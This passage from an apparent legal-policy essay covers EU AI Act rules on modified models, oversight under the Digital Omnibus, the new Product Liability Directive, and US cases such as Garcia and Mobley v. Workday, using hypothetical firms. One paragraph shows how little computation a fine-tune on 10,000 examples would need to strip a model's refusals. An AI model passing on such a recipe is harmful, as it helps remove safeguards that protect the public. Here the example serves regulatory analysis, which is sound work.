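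Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries these rules out on recruitment:

| Change | Does it trigger new duties? |
|---|---|
| An employer extends a CV-ranking tool to promotions, with new staff data and video analysis | Probably, if the assessment did not foresee it |
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot system | Yes, and the company becomes the provider |
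| HR staff rank candidates by hand but summarise CVs with a general assistant | Unclear |
| An employer retrains its tool on the past year's applications | Unclear |
| An employer lowers the interview cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| The vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one | Depends on what the assessment foresaw |

Whether a change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the original one. If Siftwell's assessment covers retraining and new versions of Heron, those changes are "foreseen" and don't require another. That is reasonable for routine maintenance, but a new version of the model could also introduce a new fault.

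Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system scores the risk of surgery and a second system, which monitors patients afterwards, uses the score to set its alarm threshold. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the second system may raise alarms at the wrong times even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and nobody takes on a new duty under Article 25.

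He suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. That would help with gradual change within one system but would do little for the hospital, where the problem arises between two systems. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain when he wrote in June 2026.

### Small changes below the one-third line

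For models, as opposed to systems, the rough threshold is a third of the original training computation, which the Commission set in guidelines of July 2025. Heron would cross it by training on more than 8 trillion tokens, about a third of the text that Aldermoor used. Schnurr still cited these guidelines as current in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have replaced the number since.

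Suppose someone obtains Heron's weights and trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each in which an assistant answers everything. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^18 operations. The threshold is 10^25, more than 1.6 million times higher. A machine with eight of the chips that trained Heron could do the work in about half an hour.

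The threshold is only an "indicative criterion" (European Commission, 2025). The underlying test also covers a significant change in systemic risk, which removing the refusals could well cause, so the Commission could treat this modifier as a provider. But a firm reading the guidelines will naturally look at the threshold, and it would have a good argument against a fine for a change so far below it.

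The guidelines leave responsibility for small changes with the original provider. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how a modification large enough to cross the threshold would change the systemic risk. This implies that Aldermoor should foresee much of what people can do with smaller modifications. That makes sense for the removal of refusals, a well-known technique, but less so for Siftwell's old CVs, because Aldermoor has no idea what prejudices they contain.

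Several small changes can also add up without any one firm crossing the threshold. If three firms in turn each add a fifth of Heron's original training computation, the final model has had 60% more training than Heron. If the model carries no systemic risk, a firm that does cross the threshold needs to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on the upper-level duties too.

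### Measuring the change in behaviour

Computation is a proxy for how much a model has changed, but a regulator could measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do so.

One measure compares capability profiles. Testers score both versions of the model in four broad cognitive domains and add up the sizes of the differences, so if one score rises by 1 and another falls by 0.5, the distance is 1.5. Changes in the same direction accumulate, so the measure would deal with the case of the three firms above, provided the regulator compared the final model with the original.

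The other compares answers one question at a time. Suppose the two versions sort 1,000 CVs into "qualified" and "not qualified". The original is right on 90% of them, the altered version on 80%, and they agree on 86%. That sounds like nearly the same model, but two independent models with these success rates would agree on 74% by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A statistic called CAPA allows for this:

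(0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the two are no more alike than independent models would be.

Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards comparing capability profiles, because general-purpose models do many things and a comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. This looks like the wrong preference for detecting harmful changes. A version of Heron without its refusals may be exactly as good at science and languages as the original, so the distance between their capability profiles would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. Comparing answers would reveal the missing refusals if the test included dangerous requests, and a new prejudice against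 foreign diplomas if it included questions about them.

The study sets no threshold for either measure, treating that as a policy choice. It also suggests experiments to measure how well easily measured indicators, such as computation and the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour. The Commission could keep a compute threshold for large modifications and also require anyone who publishes an altered version of a systemic-risk model to run a short test of its refusals and dangerous skills. Companies could afford the test, but anonymous hobbyists would ignore the requirement, as they would any other rule.

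### One supervisor or two

Under the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office has had sole charge since 2 August 2026 of most AI systems that come from the same provider or corporate group as the underlying model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). The Office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

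*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions for systems under EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices, and for systems that courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions use. National authorities supervise these even if one company built both the model and the system. If Wren's developer bought the medical software company that uses its model, national authorities would still supervise the sepsis software.

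If Aldermoor bought Siftwell, supervision of the hiring tool would probably move from a national authority to the AI Office, even if the tool and its risks stayed the same. The employer in Ghent would stay under national supervision, because the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extend the Office's competence only to deployers in the same group. A national authority can ask the Office to act on a system it supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

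Joint supervision has a clear advantage when the model and the system both contribute to a harm, because one authority can demand the records of both. But it covers only the cases where those records are easiest to get. When the model and the system come from unrelated companies that blame each other, two authorities still have to combine their evidence.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

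Directive 2024/2853 replaces EU rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The recitals do not mention models separately, but a model is also software.

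Suppose the medical software that contains Wren fails to detect a patient's sepsis, and the patient suffers €400,000 in harm. Under the new rules, the case would go roughly as follows.

- The patient can sue the software company as the product's manufacturer. Wren's developer made a component, and is liable as well if the component was defective and made the product defective.
- If both are liable, the patient can collect the full €400,000 from either. The firms then settle between themselves who owes what, under national law.
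- The patient has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- A company that fails to disclose it faces a presumption that its product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

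These rules take much of the attribution problem away from the victim. The patient does not have to show how much of the error came from Wren and how much from the software around it, because a claim against the software company succeeds either way. The firms, which have the logs, have to argue about their shares. Wren's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the software company's instructions.

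Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software, a software update or a missing safety update that was within its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

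The directive leaves several gaps. Software that hospitals already have stays under the old rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. The directive works through national laws, so victims may have to wait in countries that adopt theirs late. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. Information as such is not a product, so it is open to dispute whether the directive covers harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice while working as designed.

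The most important gap for Ines is in the directive's definition of damage, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The recitals exclude discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim, so a wrongly rejected applicant gets no compensation under the directive.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped her. The Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that autumn.

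Ines can still use equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, the employer has to prove there was none. But her claim would be against the company in Ghent, which knows less about the fault than anyone else in the chain.

### Two American cases

American courts have had to apply older law to the same question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on the underlying technology, arguing that Google had supplied components of the product.

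Under the usual American rule, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Google replied that it had not designed or run the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim against Google go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but because Google had close ties to Character.AI, it is a poor guide to the liability of a developer that only rents out a model.

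*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a software vendor further down the chain. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the rejection of some candidates and the recommendation of others. Otherwise employers could avoid the law by handing decisions to a vendor.

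In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. It denies that its tools make hiring decisions. In early 2026 the case was still under way, and no court had ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

If Siftwell operated in the United States, this reasoning could make it liable for rejections by all its customers. It would probably not extend to Aldermoor, which offers a general model and has not taken on anyone's hiring. The employers' reach would therefore increase Siftwell's liability, while Aldermoor, which has even greater reach, would have some protection because its product is so general.

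### What contracts do with the bill

The outcome of most disputes between firms in the chain will depend on their contracts. Standard terms for renting a model usually make the customer responsible for how it uses the output and limit the provider's liability, often to the past twelve months' fees. Large providers commonly offer an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, against copyright claims. They rarely offer one against claims for discrimination or injury, and many require the customer to indemnify them if its use of the model leads to a lawsuit.

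Suppose Siftwell pays €60,000 a year for Heron and has to pay rejected applicants €900,000. If a court or an arbitrator attributed five-ninths of the harm to Heron, Aldermoor's share would be €500,000. If Aldermoor's liability were capped at one year's fees, Siftwell would get €60,000 from it and bear the other €440,000 on top of its own share.

The new directive stops manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but firms can still shift the cost among themselves. It specifically provides for one such arrangement, in which a manufacturer waives its right to claim the money back from a small software company whose component it uses. This protects a start-up that sells to a car maker, but not one that buys from Aldermoor.

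This imbalance appears in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a Bertelsmann Stiftung study supported by the German AI Association. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Participants raised problems including unclear responsibilities, the transfer of liability along the chain and dependence on large providers. The sample is small, but these complaints are what one would expect when a firm like Siftwell has to accept a supplier's standard terms.

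### Upstream or downstream

*Upstream* here means the model provider, and *downstream* means the firms that build on the model or use the result. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and in Heron's case these criteria don't all point to the same firm. Both Aldermoor and Siftwell profit. Aldermoor controls the weights, has the staff and money to investigate a fault, and can repair the model once for everyone. Siftwell knew that its tool would decide who gets an interview, and could have tested it on a few hundred CVs before selling it.

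The best argument for placing more responsibility on Aldermoor is that Siftwell often cannot prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. It can notice that the tool undervalues foreign diplomas, but it can't see why, and its workaround may fail with the next version. If Siftwell has twelve employees, it also can't pay for much of the damage. A model provider that doesn't have to pay for the damage its faults cause has less reason to look for those faults.

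However, Aldermoor would have to insure itself against uses it doesn't know about. It might respond by changing its terms to ban uses in hiring and medicine, or by charging every customer more. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duties look uncertain or excessive, and that the loss would be greatest where AI could do the most good, such as in medical treatment. CERRE (2025) argues that AI agents shift much of the risk to choices about deployment, and this strengthens the case for downstream duties.

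It would be sensible to divide liability by the kind of fault. An invented drug name is wrong in every product, so the model provider should carry most of the cost. A cut-off that excludes good applicants in Ghent is the choice of the employer or Siftwell. When a harm results only from both faults together, the victim should be able to collect from either firm, as under the Product Liability Directive, and there is no good reason to treat discrimination differently from injury. Hacker, Kilian and Costas ask for liability rules that cover the whole value chain, especially modified models. The voluntary reference repository they suggest for general-purpose models might also help a small firm find out what it is buying.

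Reach makes the choice more consequential. If 300 firms built on Heron each faced a bill of €900,000, and a fault in Heron accounted for five-ninths of the harm in every case, Aldermoor's share would be €150 million. The claims would arrive together because they all stem from the same fault. But if the law or the contracts left the whole bill with the downstream firms, that €150 million would fall on 300 smaller companies. Some of them would go bankrupt, and the people they had harmed would have valid claims but nobody to pay them.
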